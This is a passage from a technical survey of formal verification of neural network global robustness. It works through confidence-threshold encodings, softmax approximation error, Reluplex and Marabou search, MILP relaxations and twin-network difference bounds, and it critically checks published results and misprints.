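These n − 1 linear inequalities all hold exactly when the margin exceeds ln(τ / (1 − τ)). Athavale and colleagues use this condition, with ≥ in place of >, in TwoSafe's linear programs. For the symmetric property, it applies to both copies. For the asymmetric property, they set the second threshold to 0.5, so the required margin is ln 1 = 0 and x′ only has to be in the other class.

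With more than two classes, the condition is too weak, because it limits each rival class separately and ignores their combined effect on the confidence. For example, with ten classes and τ = 0.9, the required lead is ln 9, about 2.20. If class i leads each of its nine rivals by exactly ln 9, each rival adds 1/9 to the sum, for a total of 1, and the confidence is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. An input with a confidence barely above 0.5 can therefore satisfy a condition meant to require 0.9.

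In general, the lowest confidence that can pass is τ / (τ + (n − 1)(1 − τ)). For ten classes, this is about 0.92 at τ = 0.99 but only 0.14 at τ = 0.6, so the condition works best at high thresholds. The slack is largest when all the rival classes have equal scores. It nearly disappears when one rival scores far above the others, because the other terms in the sum are then negligible.

The same reasoning gives a condition that is sufficient but not necessary for high confidence. If class i leads every rival by more than ln((n − 1)τ / (1 − τ)), the n − 1 terms of the sum add up to less than (1 − τ)/τ, so the confidence exceeds τ. For ten classes and τ = 0.9, this lead is ln 81, about 4.39. A user can run the query with both thresholds. If the query with 2.20 is *unsat*, the property holds, and if the query with 4.39 returns a violation, the property fails. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

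### The complete query for the small network

For ε = 0.05 and τ = 0.55, the symmetric query with x in class A and x′ in class B looks like this:

| Part | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ x1′ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2′ ≤ 1 |
| Values entering the ReLUs | z1 = x1 − x2, z2 = x2 − x1 | z1′ = x1′ − x2′, z2′ = x2′ − x1′ |
| ReLUs | h1 = ReLU(z1), h2 = ReLU(z2) | h1′ = ReLU(z1′), h2′ = ReLU(z2′) |
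| Logits | y_A = 4·h1, y_B = 4·h2 | y_A′ = 4·h1′, y_B′ = 4·h2′ |
| Class and confidence | y_A − y_B ≥ 0.2006 | y_B′ − y_A′ ≥ 0.2006 |

The distance limit connects the copies:

−0.05 ≤ x1 − x1′ ≤ 0.05 and −0.05 ≤ x2 − x2′ ≤ 0.05

The query needs no separate constraint on the class, because a lead of 0.2006 already puts the input in the right class. The exact threshold is ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20067…, and rounding it down is safe because the lower threshold still admits every input that meets the exact one.

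The query is *unsat*, and here the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. The logit difference y_A − y_B equals 4(x1 − x2), so the confidence constraint on the first copy requires x1 − x2 ≥ 0.05015. The constraint on the second copy requires x2′ − x1′ ≥ 0.05015. Adding the two gives

(x1 − x1′) + (x2′ − x2) ≥ 0.1003

The distance limit keeps each bracketed term at or below 0.05, so their sum cannot exceed 0.1 and no pair satisfies the query. Swapping the two copies covers the case where x is in B and x′ is in A, so the symmetric property holds.

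Rounding the required lead from 0.2006 down to 0.2 would change the result. The solver could then return the pair (0.525, 0.475) and (0.475, 0.525), which the network puts in different classes. This counterexample would be spurious because the network's confidence on each input is 0.5498, just below the threshold of 0.55.

For the asymmetric property, the last constraint on the second copy becomes y_B′ − y_A′ ≥ 0, and everything else stays the same. This query is *sat*. One possible answer is the pair (0.54, 0.46) and (0.49, 0.51). The network puts the first point in A with confidence 0.579 and the second in B with confidence 0.520.

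### Encoding softmax itself

The 2024 encoding of Athavale and colleagues does not convert the confidence threshold into a lead. It adds an approximate softmax layer to the network, so that confidence becomes a value the solver can compute and compare with τ. For class i, let M be the largest logit among the other classes, so that y_i − M is the lead of class i over its strongest rival. Let L be the logarithm of the sum of e^(y_j) over the other classes. With σ for the sigmoid function, softmax is exactly

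softmax(y)_i = σ(y_i − L)

The sum inside L has n − 1 terms. The largest is e^M, and none of the others is larger, so L lies between M and M + ln(n − 1). Since σ is increasing, a larger L means a smaller softmax value, which gives

σ(y_i − M − ln(n − 1)) ≤ softmax(y)_i ≤ σ(y_i − M)

The paper prints the lower bound with a plus sign before log(n − 1), but this must be a misprint for a minus sign. For three equal logits, each softmax output is 1/3, but the printed formula gives a lower bound of σ(ln 2) = 2/3. Changing the sign to a minus gives σ(−ln 2) = 1/3, which is exact. The error formula in the paper's appendix also works only with the minus sign.

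The sigmoid still contains an exponential, so Athavale and colleagues replace it with straight segments. They use the Remez algorithm, which iteratively reduces the largest gap between a function and its approximation. With the maximum error δ set to 0.005, the approximation has 35 segments.

Marabou has no "if" constraint to select the right segment, so they use the shape of the curve. The sigmoid bends upwards for negative arguments, where the right segment is the one with the largest value. For positive arguments it bends downwards, and the right segment is the one with the smallest value. With two segments on each side, q1 and q2 on the left and q3 and q4 on the right, the construction is

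S = min(max(0, q1, q2), 0.5) + max(min(1, q3, q4), 0.5) − 0.5

On the left half, the second term stays at 0.5 and cancels the final −0.5, so the sum equals the first term. On the right half, the first term stays at 0.5, so the sum equals the second. (The paper prints the second term with the constants 0.5 and 1 exchanged, which would make it equal to 1 everywhere.) The encoding repeats this for every class and takes the largest result as the confidence. A five-class network therefore needs 175 segments for each softmax layer.

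The layer uses the lower bound, minus δ, as its softmax value. The result is never above the true confidence, and the question is how far below it can be. Writing α for e^(M − y_i), the gap between the upper and lower bounds is

1/(1 + α) − 1/(1 + (n − 1)α) = (n − 2)α / ((1 + α)(1 + (n − 1)α))

For the winning class, α lies between 0 and 1. The gap is largest at α = 1/√(n − 1), where it equals (n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)². The sigmoid approximation adds at most 2δ, so the full error bound is

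b = (n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ

To prove robustness for confidence above τ, the user runs the query with the threshold τ − b. The query then covers every input whose true confidence exceeds τ, because the approximate confidence of such an input is above τ − b. The soundness theorem also requires the approximate confidence to exceed 1/2, which is guaranteed for all these inputs only if τ − b is at least 1/2.

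| Classes | b for δ = 0.005 | Lowest τ the theorem can cover | Lowest confidence that passes at τ = 0.9, softmax layer | Lowest confidence that passes at τ = 0.9, linear condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.510 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.182 | 0.682 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.343 | 0.843 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.510 | none | – | 0.50 |

For ten classes, the first part of the bound is 1/2. Even with a perfect sigmoid approximation, τ would have to be at least 1, and no confidence exceeds 1. The guarantee is therefore empty for the ten-class networks common in image classification. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can handle only networks with two to five outputs.

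In 2026, Athavale and colleagues gave a higher error of up to 0.40 for the older encoding with five outputs, and wrote that the error grows linearly with the number of classes. Neither statement fits the formula, which gives 0.333 for five outputs, or 0.343 with the sigmoid error. A bound of 0.40 would require δ to be about 0.033 instead of 0.005. The growth also slows as classes are added, since the first part of the bound rises by 0.33 between two and five classes, by 0.17 between five and ten, and never reaches 1.

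The error does affect results in practice, though. On a particle-classification network with five classes, at ε = 0.001 and τ = 0.9, the older encoding returned a counterexample to the asymmetric property after 1.30 seconds. TwoSafe, with the linear condition, proved the same property in 0.70 seconds, and a manual check confirmed that the counterexample was spurious. The two tools also analyse the network differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the confidence encoding.

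The softmax layer is more complicated than a threshold requires. The upper bound σ(y_i − M) exceeds τ exactly when the lead y_i − M exceeds ln(τ / (1 − τ)), which is the linear condition again. The linear condition needs no segments, no δ and no upper limit on the number of classes, and it admits fewer low-confidence inputs than the softmax layer in every row of the table. With two classes it is exact, while the softmax layer still has the sigmoid error. The layer remains useful if a property needs confidence as a number, for example to limit how far confidence can fall between x and x′.

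The published soundness proof has a small gap. It relies on the approximate and real networks agreeing on the class of both x and x′, but the paper shows this only for inputs with an approximate confidence above 1/2. The asymmetric property doesn't require this of x′. A query can avoid the problem by determining the class from the logits and using the softmax layer only for the confidence threshold, because the class with the largest logit always has the largest softmax value.

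Newer versions of Marabou accept sigmoid and softmax constraints directly, but according to Wu and colleagues, the complete search procedure handles neither. For the sigmoid, Marabou can start from a linear approximation and refine it where a candidate solution violates the true constraint. It has no such refinement for softmax.

### One graph with a box of inputs

The query so far depends on constraints that connect the two inputs, but some verifiers accept only a box, with a separate range for each input component. These verifiers check whether one output is non-negative everywhere in the box. Boetius and Leue showed in 2023 how to express a two-copy property in that form. They added small fixed networks to the graph that the verifier analyses, before the two copies to impose the distance limit and after them to compare the classes.

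The graph takes an input x and a perturbation d. The box restricts x to the domain and each component of d to values between −ε and ε. The first copy receives x. The second receives x + d after a clipping step that moves any component outside the domain back to the nearest bound:

x′ = clip(x + d)

The graph generates exactly the pairs of inputs in the domain that are within l_∞ distance ε of each other. Every generated pair is within this distance because x is in the domain, so clipping never increases the distance from x. Every such pair x, x′ is generated when d = x′ − x, which needs no clipping. Without clipping, proofs would still be valid, but a counterexample could contain an input outside the domain.

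A network can perform the clipping because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b and min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b). For a domain between 0 and 1, each component needs two ReLUs:

clip(v) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(v))

This adds four ReLUs for the small network and 1,568 for a 28 by 28 pixel image.

Another fixed network combines the two copies' outputs into one number s that is non-negative exactly when the pair satisfies the property. It takes the minimum over conditions joined by "and" and the maximum over those joined by "or". For the (ε, δ) output property, s is δ minus the largest absolute difference between corresponding outputs. For Leino and colleagues' definition with an abstain class, Boetius and Leue build a test that passes if either copy abstains or both have the same class. If several classes tie for the largest score, the test counts any shared class as agreement, so it never reports a violation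 when both copies have a tie between the same two classes.

The symmetric confidence property fits the same scheme with the linear condition. Let v = y_A − y_B and v′ = y_A′ − y_B′ in the small network, and let t = 0.2006 be the required lead. A violation needs v and −v′ both above t, or −v and v′ both above t, so the output is

s = t − max(min(v, −v′), min(−v, v′))

The full query for ε = 0.05 and τ = 0.55 asks the verifier to prove that s ≥ 0 whenever each component of x is between 0 and 1 and each component of d is between −0.05 and 0.05. The smallest value of s is 0.0006, because the largest lead that both inputs can have at once is 0.2. The property therefore holds, which agrees with the result of the two-copy query.

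A box of perturbations limits the l_∞ distance between x and x′. To limit the l_1 distance, the final network can also receive x and x′ and output max(s, ‖x − x′‖_1 − ε), so that pairs more than ε apart pass automatically. ReLUs can compute the l_1 distance exactly, since |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a), but not the l_2 distance, which is not piecewise linear.

Boetius and Leue proved that the combined graph passes the sign check exactly when the original network has the property, but they ran no experiments. They recommended α,β-CROWN, a verifier that already accepts general graphs of this kind. It is also a strong candidate on speed, since Wu and colleagues report that it solved 721 instances in the 2023 competition for neural network verifiers, against 594 for Marabou in second place. However, the competition did not test graphs like these, and the construction makes more of the problem nonlinear.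 Clipping adds ReLUs that linear constraints would make unnecessary, and for ten classes the final maximum covers 90 ordered pairs, whereas separate queries would each fix the two classes in advance.

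## Solving the query directly, and where that stops

To decide a robustness query, a solver searches through combinations of ReLU phases. The simplest search solves a separate linear program for every combination, at most 16 for the two copies of the small network. Reluplex and Marabou delay choosing phases for as long as possible to avoid solving most of these programs.

### Simplex with repairs

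The simplex algorithm gives every variable a value and changes the values step by step. The linear equations always hold, but variables may temporarily lie outside their bounds. The equations express some of the variables, the *basic* ones, in terms of the others. The algorithm can change a non-basic variable directly, and the equations then determine the new values of the basic ones. To bring a basic variable back within its bounds, the algorithm first swaps its role with that of a non-basic variable whose bounds allow the needed change. This swap is called a *pivot*. If no such non-basic variable exists, the linear constraints have no solution.

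Katz and colleagues extended this tolerance to ReLUs in Reluplex, which lets a ReLU's output variable h temporarily differ from max(0, z). Reluplex first brings all variables within their bounds. Then it picks a ReLU whose values don't match and repairs it by changing either z or h. The repair may push other variables out of bounds, which must then be corrected. Reluplex splits the search into two cases, z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0, only when the same ReLU has needed five repairs. Katz and colleagues chose this threshold by experiment.

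The asymmetric query for the small network, with ε = 0.05 and τ = 0.55, is short enough to follow by hand. The first input must be in class A with a lead of at least 0.2006, and the second must be in class B with a lead of at least 0.01, which excludes ties. All variables start at zero.

| Step | Change | x | x′ | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Neither copy has the required lead |
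| 1 | h1 = 0.06, h2′ = 0.04 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | z1 and z2′ are still 0, so two ReLUs don't match |
| 2 | z1 = 0.06, which raises x1 | (0.06, 0) | (0, 0) | x1 and x1′ are 0.06 apart |
| 3 | x1′ = 0.01 | (0.06, 0) | (0.01, 0) | Neither ReLU in the second copy matches |
| 4 | z2′ = 0.04, which raises x2′ | (0.06, 0) | (0.01, 0.05) | Nothing |

The network puts (0.06, 0) in A with confidence 0.560 and (0.01, 0.05) in B with confidence 0.540, so the pair is a genuine counterexample. The numbers in a real run would be less round, but the solver could reach an answer in the same way, without any splits.

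### Bounds that settle phases

Reluplex also tightens bounds as it searches. If an equation expresses one variable in terms of others, the bounds on the others imply bounds on that variable. Once the bounds on z exclude one of a ReLU's two phases, the solver never has to split on that ReLU.

In the query above, bounds settle everything before the first repair. A lead of 0.2006 in the first copy requires h1 to be at least 0.05015, so the first ReLU is active. Since z2 = −z1, the other one is inactive. In the second copy, a lead of 0.01 for B requires h2′ to be at least 0.0025, which makes that ReLU active and its partner inactive. The class and confidence conditions have now fixed all four phases, and what remains is one linear program:

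x1 − x2 ≥ 0.05015 and x2′ − x1′ ≥ 0.0025

−0.05 ≤ x1 − x1′ ≤ 0.05 and −0.05 ≤ x2 − x2′ ≤ 0.05

with every input between 0 and 1. One solution is (0.53, 0.47) and (0.48, 0.52), which is the pair from the table with 0.47 added to every component. The answer is *sat*, and the asymmetric property fails. If the query allowed ties, these simple bounds would not fix the phases in the second copy, because h1′ and h2′ could both be zero.

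Bounds alone prove the symmetric query *unsat*. The first copy's confidence condition and the distance limit keep z2′ at or below 0.04985, but the second copy's confidence condition requires z2′ to be at least 0.05015.

A contradiction like this can also turn up after many splits. The solver then works out which splits caused it. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the solver has made eight nested splits when it finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth. It can undo the last three at once, without trying their alternatives.

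### What Marabou changed

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex. In version 2.0 (Wu and colleagues, 2024), a procedure called DeepSoI replaces Reluplex's repairs by default. DeepSoI swaps each undecided ReLU for a looser set of linear constraints and adds up how far the current values violate the real ReLUs. It then uses a linear solver and some random moves to try to bring this total down to zero, which would mean it has found a solution. If the total gets stuck above zero, Marabou splits on the ReLU with the greatest estimated effect on it. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI is certain to reach a solution if one exists and was consistently faster than Reluplex in tests.

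Marabou 2.0 also does more to tighten bounds. Whenever the search reaches a new state, the solver propagates the latest bounds through the network layer by layer and passes the tighter ones back to the search. Splits now change only variable bounds and add no equations. This change cut the running time of the simplex component by more than half.

Wu and colleagues compared the new version with an early one on 745 queries, with a one-hour limit on each. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. The queries came from work on loops in robot navigation, image changes such as haze, patterns of neuron activity, and explanations of a network's decisions. None of these is a global robustness problem, so the gain on two-copy robustness queries could be larger or smaller.

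Marabou can also divide a query among several processors. By default, it divides the input ranges if the query has at most ten inputs, and otherwise it splits on ReLUs. A two-copy query has two inputs for every feature, so the default is to divide input ranges only for networks with up to five features. In 2024 the developers were adding a way for the solver to learn from contradictions, and they planned support for series of similar queries. That support would suit global robustness, because the queries for different pairs of classes share both copies of the network and the distance limit.

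### The mixed-integer alternative

The MILP encoding uses a variable a, which is 0 or 1, to select the phase of each unstable ReLU. The other ReLUs are already linear, so they don't need one. The four inequalities for each unstable ReLU are called *big-M constraints* because a large constant makes the inequalities for the unselected phase hold automatically.

The solver first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1. This turns each ReLU into a triangle:

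h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

where l and u are the bounds on z. If even this relaxed problem has no solution, the query is *unsat*. Otherwise the solver picks an a with a fractional value and creates two subproblems, one with a = 0 and one with a = 1. Good bounds matter a great deal here. With l = −1 and u = 1, the triangle lets h rise to 0.5 at z = 0, where the true value is 0. With careless bounds of −10 and 10, h could rise to 5, and the solver would need more splits to rule out false solutions.

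The MILP form is convenient for computing how much an output can change. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) uses it to maximize the change in an output over all pairs of inputs within distance ε of each other. The maximum is the smallest δ for which the output property holds. A solver that returns only *sat* or *unsat* needs a series of queries with different values of δ to approximate it.

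For yes-or-no questions, the early evidence favoured Reluplex. Katz and colleagues gave several solvers eight simple queries about networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex answered all eight, in between 2 and 93 seconds. The MILP solver Gurobi answered three in about a second each and ran out of time on the other five. Its logs showed that those five were the ones where it had to split. Among the general SMT solvers, which had no built-in support for ReLU, Yices and MathSAT answered two queries each, and Z3 and CVC4 answered none.

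All eight queries were satisfiable, however, which may suit a method that works towards a solution. They also involved only one copy of a network and used 2017 software. Wu and colleagues now regard Gurobi and Marabou's own search as complementary. Marabou has a mode that tightens the bounds itself and then passes the whole problem to Gurobi, so a user can try both on the same query.

### Why the cost grows so fast

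The proof by Katz and colleagues that verification is NP-complete shows how a network can contain a logic puzzle. In the puzzle, known as 3-SAT, one has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause joins three terms by "or", and each term is a variable or its negation. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can evaluate a clause with terms q1, q2 and q3:

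1 − ReLU(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

The result is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the query requires a total of n. Any solver that decides such queries therefore also solves the puzzle, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

Since the inputs are real numbers, the query must also force each one to be 0 or 1. The construction in the paper's appendix doesn't do this, because it allows x = 0.5. The theorem still holds, because the query can require x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 instead. For x between 0 and 1, the left side is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, so it is zero only at those two values.

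It concerns queries about a single network, but a small addition extends it to global robustness. Let s(x) be the total for the clauses minus a large penalty for every input that is not 0 or 1. Then s equals n at any solution to the puzzle, and if there is no solution, s never exceeds n − 1. The extended network takes an extra input t between 0 and 1 and returns ReLU(t + s(x) − n). If the puzzle has no solution, the output is always zero and the network is perfectly robust. If it has one, the output at that solution equals t, so it changes by ε whenever t does. Checking the (ε, δ) output property for any δ below ε therefore shows whether the puzzle has a solution.

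If each copy has k unstable ReLUs, the two copies together have 2^(2k) possible combinations of phases. For k = 15, that is about 1.1 billion, compared with 32,768 for a single copy, and for k = 50 it is about 10^30. The number of classes matters much less, because the queries for different pairs of classes can run in parallel.

In a global query, k is often close to the total number of ReLUs, because the domain is so wide that bounds fix few phases in advance. Tests of local robustness by Katz and colleagues suggest how much a wider domain can slow the solver. At one input of an ACAS Xu network, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove robustness for a radius of 0.01 but 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for a radius of 0.1.

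The worst case is pessimistic, though, because most combinations of phases may never occur. In the small network, x1 is either larger or smaller than x2, apart from ties, so each copy uses only two of its four combinations and the pair uses four of 16. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 50 ReLUs, each ReLU changes phase along a straight line. Fifty lines divide the plane into at most 1,276 regions, so one copy uses at most 1,276 of about 10^15 combinations. The distance limit helps further, because x′ has to lie in the same region as x or in one nearby. This argument weakens as the number of inputs grows, and with 50 inputs or more, 50 ReLUs in one layer can produce every combination.

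Evidence from trained networks also suggests that a solver needs to consider far fewer cases than the worst case. Katz and colleagues often found that once the solver had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, bounds fixed the rest. Proving one property on 41 of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, took about 1.5 million splits in total, or some 37,000 per network. That is far fewer than 2^300, but the proofs still took 2.7 hours on average, and four more networks reached the time limit. These queries involved one copy of the network and a restricted part of the input space. Katz and colleagues also counted splits, not the combinations of ReLU states that inputs actually produce. Unused combinations help a solver only if it can rule out many of them at once with little computation.

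### The first attempts with two copies

In the Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues tried the two-copy form of the output property and proved it only on small networks. In their other 2017 paper, they reported that Reluplex could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

For the time being, they recommended a compromise that limits how much each output score can change around one given input and needs only one copy of the network. They tested it at five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, within a radius of 0.018. Most runs took less than 25 minutes on one machine, but one proof took more than ten hours. Running it on five machines in parallel reduced that to about two and a half hours.

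For the global property, they proposed dividing the domain into pieces and checking each on a separate machine, ideally with pieces chosen so that many ReLUs have a fixed phase. Each check should restrict only x to its piece and let x′ lie up to ε outside it. If both inputs had to lie in the same piece, the solver would never compare two close inputs on opposite sides of a border.

### Four tabular datasets in Marabou

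In 2024, Athavale and colleagues tested their encoding of the asymmetric confidence property in Marabou. They trained one fully connected network on each of four public datasets about people.

| Dataset | Prediction | Classes | Accuracy | Robustness result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Good or bad credit risk | 2 | 0.71 | Counterexamples for τ below 0.7, proofs above 0.75 |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 2 | 0.77 | Proofs for τ above 0.5 |
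| Law School | Passing the bar exam | 2 | 0.94 | Proofs for τ above 0.5 |
| COMPAS | Risk of reoffending | 3 | 0.74 | Proofs for τ above 0.5 |

According to the paper, the networks had up to 50 neurons, and larger ones were no more accurate. In 2026, Athavale and colleagues wrote that this approach scales to 15 ReLUs. The two figures could both be right if the first includes input and output neurons, since every value of a categorical feature has its own input neuron.

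On German Credit, the distance limit ranged from 0.001 to 1 and the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. The plotted times reach 60 seconds per query, and the proofs on the other three datasets took at most 50 seconds, on a 64-core processor. Athavale and colleagues also used binary search, starting at 0.5, to find the lowest threshold at which the German Credit network is robust. The search took 45 seconds and gave 0.75, to the nearest 0.05.

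These results may be weaker than they sound. Athavale and colleagues write that the German Credit network is robust for all input distances when confidence is at least 0.75. But with no limit on distance, any confident input in one class and any input in the other form a counterexample. The network does return both classes, since queries with lower thresholds found disagreements. Taken literally, then, the claim can be true only if no input has a confidence above 0.75, which would make the proof vacuous. They tested distances only up to 1, and whether that covers the whole domain depends on how they scaled the features, which they don't describe. A single-copy query could check whether any input exceeds the threshold. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that networks with low confidence can be vacuously safe, but they don't report the highest confidence their networks reach.

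The Adult and Law School results raise a similar doubt. With two classes, every input except a tie has a confidence above 0.5. At τ = 0.5, the property is therefore almost the same as the plain property, which no network can satisfy on a box-shaped domain if it uses both classes. If the proofs hold down to 0.5, these two networks either return a single class or change class only when a categorical feature changes. An accuracy of 0.94 would not be evidence against this if about 94% of the students in the data passed the exam. Short proof times on such networks are weak evidence of how Marabou would perform on a network with a real decision boundary.

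### The fairness queries

Athavale and colleagues also ran queries for global fairness, in which the two inputs must differ in a sensitive attribute.

| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | τ | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Gender | 0.5 | *unsat* | 10 s |
| German Credit | Age | 0.5 | *unsat* | 11 s |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | *sat* | 7 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | *sat* | 18 s |
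| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | *sat* | 26 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | *unsat* | 171 min |

In the last two rows, raising the threshold from 0.99 to 0.999 changed the answer from *sat* to *unsat* and made the query take about 400 times as long. The solver can answer *sat* as soon as it finds one pair, but it has to exclude every pair to answer *unsat*.

The proofs for German Credit are surprising because, at τ = 0.5, they mean that changing a person's gender never changes the class, even right next to the decision boundary, where a slight influence would be enough to change it. If the other features may also differ a little, the property is stricter. One could then move through the domain in small steps, switching gender at each step, and the class could never change. That would be hard to reconcile with the robustness counterexamples on the same dataset. The paper doesn't give the tolerances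 for the other features, so a reader can't tell which version the solver proved.

The COMPAS network has three classes, so its softmax approximation can be off by 0.171. Athavale and colleagues ran the real network on the counterexample that Marabou returned for a threshold of 0.99 and found a confidence of 0.969, so the *sat* answer does not establish a violation at 0.99. They conclude that the network is unfair for thresholds below 0.969 and certainly fair above 0.999, and they leave the range between undecided.

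The claim about 0.999 doesn't fit the paper's other numbers. According to the paper, certifying 0.999 requires a query with the threshold 0.999 − 0.171 = 0.828. But under the corrected softmax formula, the counterexample with a real confidence of 0.969 has an approximate confidence of at least 0.93. If it comes from the ethnicity query, as the discussion suggests, it would also have satisfied the query at 0.828, so that query could not have returned *unsat*. In that case, the 171-minute run must have used a threshold of at least 0.93. Adding the allowance of 0.171 gives more than 1, so the soundness theorem certifies nothing. A finer estimate might support part of the claim, because the softmax error shrinks as confidence approaches 1.

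### The size limit

According to Wang and colleagues, exact methods such as Reluplex can verify the output property within a day only for networks of up to 64 neurons. Image classifiers are far larger. Part of the difficulty is that the query connects the two copies only at their inputs and outputs. If x and x′ are close, corresponding neurons in the two copies usually have similar values, but no constraint in the query encodes this directly. The solver has to derive it from the inputs, layer by layer, and it loses precision at every ReLU whose phase is not yet fixed.

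## Bounding the difference between the two copies

Several verifiers bound the difference between the two copies directly at every neuron, so the solver does not have to derive it from the inputs. They can handle networks with thousands of neurons, but they give up exactness to do so.

### What separate bounds lose

In the small two-input network, the margin of A, y_A − y_B, differs by at most 0.4 between two inputs within l_∞ distance 0.05 of each other. A verifier that bounds each copy separately computes a margin between −4 and 4 for both copies, so it can only bound the difference by 8. Each range is exact for a single copy, but the margins 4 and −4 occur only at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1 apart.

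Limiting the distance between the inputs can still leave a loose bound on the difference between the copies. Suppose a linear program contains both copies, the distance limit, and the triangle relaxation of each ReLU. When x1 = x2, the relaxation allows each ReLU to output up to 0.5 instead of 0. A feasible solution can therefore have h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0 in the first copy, and h1′ = 0 and h2′ = 0.5 in the second. The margins then differ by 4, even if the two inputs are identical. For ε = 0.05, the largest difference that the program allows is 4.2.

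Difference variables avoid most of this error. For any quantity q in the network, let Δq be its value in the first copy minus its value in the second. Both copies have the same weights and biases, so subtracting one copy's linear layer from the other's cancels the biases and leaves the weights:

z = W·h + b and z′ = W·h′ + b, so Δz = W·Δh

In the small network, Δz1 = Δx1 − Δx2. Both Δz1 and Δz2 lie between −0.1 and 0.1. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so Δh1 and Δh2 stay in the same range. Each logit can then change by at most 0.4, and the margin by at most 0.8.

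This bound is ten times tighter than 8 but still twice the true maximum. Like the 2δ rule, it proves the asymmetric confidence property only from τ ≈ 0.690 upward, rather than from 0.599, because it allows y_A to rise by 0.4 while y_B falls by 0.4.

Splitting on the ReLU phases of both copies removes the error. If x1 ≥ x2, then h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = 0. If x1 ≤ x2, then h1 = 0 and h2 = x2 − x1. The margin is 4(x1 − x2) in both cases, and the same holds for the second copy. Each of the four combinations gives a linear program whose answer is at most 0.4. Splitting in only one copy is not enough, because both ReLUs of the other copy could still be positive at once under the relaxation.

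### The rule for a ReLU difference

Suppose that z ≥ z′. The ReLU function never decreases, so h ≥ h′. Its slope never exceeds 1, so h − h′ ≤ z − z′. Therefore, 0 ≤ Δh ≤ Δz. If z ≤ z′, the same argument with the copies swapped gives Δz ≤ Δh ≤ 0. In both cases, Δh lies between 0 and Δz.

On a graph of Δh against Δz, the possible values fill two triangles that meet at the origin. Linear constraints cannot describe this shape exactly, because it is not convex. If bounds l < 0 < u on Δz are known, the tightest straight lines around both triangles are

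l(u − Δz) / (u − l) ≤ Δh ≤ u(Δz − l) / (u − l)

With l = −0.1 and u = 0.1, this becomes

(Δz − 0.1)/2 ≤ Δh ≤ (Δz + 0.1)/2

At Δz = 0, Δh is also 0, but the lines allow values from −0.05 to 0.05. This error depends on the range of Δz, which shrinks with ε, whereas the triangle's error of up to 0.5 depends on the range of z, which is wide in a global query. If Δz cannot change sign, the lines are unnecessary because the rule itself gives linear bounds.

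### The interleaving twin-network encoding

Wang and colleagues introduced this use of differences for global robustness in 2022. Their *interleaving twin-network encoding* adds variables for Δz and Δh at every hidden neuron. In a 2023 summary, Wang and colleagues illustrate the gain on a network with two inputs between −1 and 1:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + 0.5·x2)

h2 = ReLU(−0.5·x1 + x2)

y = ReLU(h1 − h2)

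For ε = 0.1, the output y can change by at most 0.2. Analysing each ReLU as a separate small problem and passing on only the resulting ranges gives a bound of 1.5 without difference variables. With them, h1 and h2 can each change by at most 0.15, which gives a bound of 0.3 for y.

Treating the layers together in one relaxed linear program gives 0.275. The two-line bounds on the hidden ReLUs imply

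Δh1 − Δh2 ≤ (Δz1 − Δz2)/2 + 0.15

Since Δz1 − Δz2 = 1.5·Δx1 − 0.5·Δx2 is at most 0.2, the right side is at most 0.25. The two lines that bound the last ReLU are drawn for a range of −0.3 to 0.3, which raises the bound to 0.275. Narrowing that range to −0.25 to 0.25 first would lower the final bound to 0.25.

Wang and colleagues report a range of −2.85 to 1.5 for the same linear program without difference variables, and call it 10.9 times too wide. That factor must be an overstatement, because in the same comparison they bound each copy's output between 0 and 1.44. The two outputs therefore cannot differ by more than 1.44, which is about seven times the true maximum.

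The full algorithm works through the network layer by layer. For each neuron, it takes the sub-network that ends at that neuron and reaches back a set number of layers. It already has ranges for the values and differences at the start of the sub-network, and it uses these to compute the ranges of the neuron's value and difference. The solver therefore handles many small optimization problems instead of one large one. Most ReLUs in each sub-network get the linear relaxation, but a limited number keep their exact mixed-integer form, which Wang and colleagues call *selective refinement*.

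The encoding alone is exact, but cutting up the network and relaxing ReLUs both lose precision, so the final number is an upper bound on the change in an output. If this bound is at most δ, the (ε, δ) output property holds. Otherwise, the answer is "unknown", because the true maximum may still be below δ.

Wang and colleagues tested the algorithm on eight networks. The five smallest predict the fuel consumption of cars and were tested with ε = 0.001. The three largest are convolutional networks for MNIST digits and were tested with ε = 2/255. The table gives one of the two outputs reported for each of these three.

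| Neurons | Reluplex | Exact MILP | Twin-network algorithm | Largest change in the output | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.0583 | 0.0657 |
| 12 | 130 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.0527 | 0.0722 |
| 16 | 8 h | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.0496 | 0.0653 |
| 32 | over 24 h | 74 s | 5 s | 0.0481 | 0.0673 |
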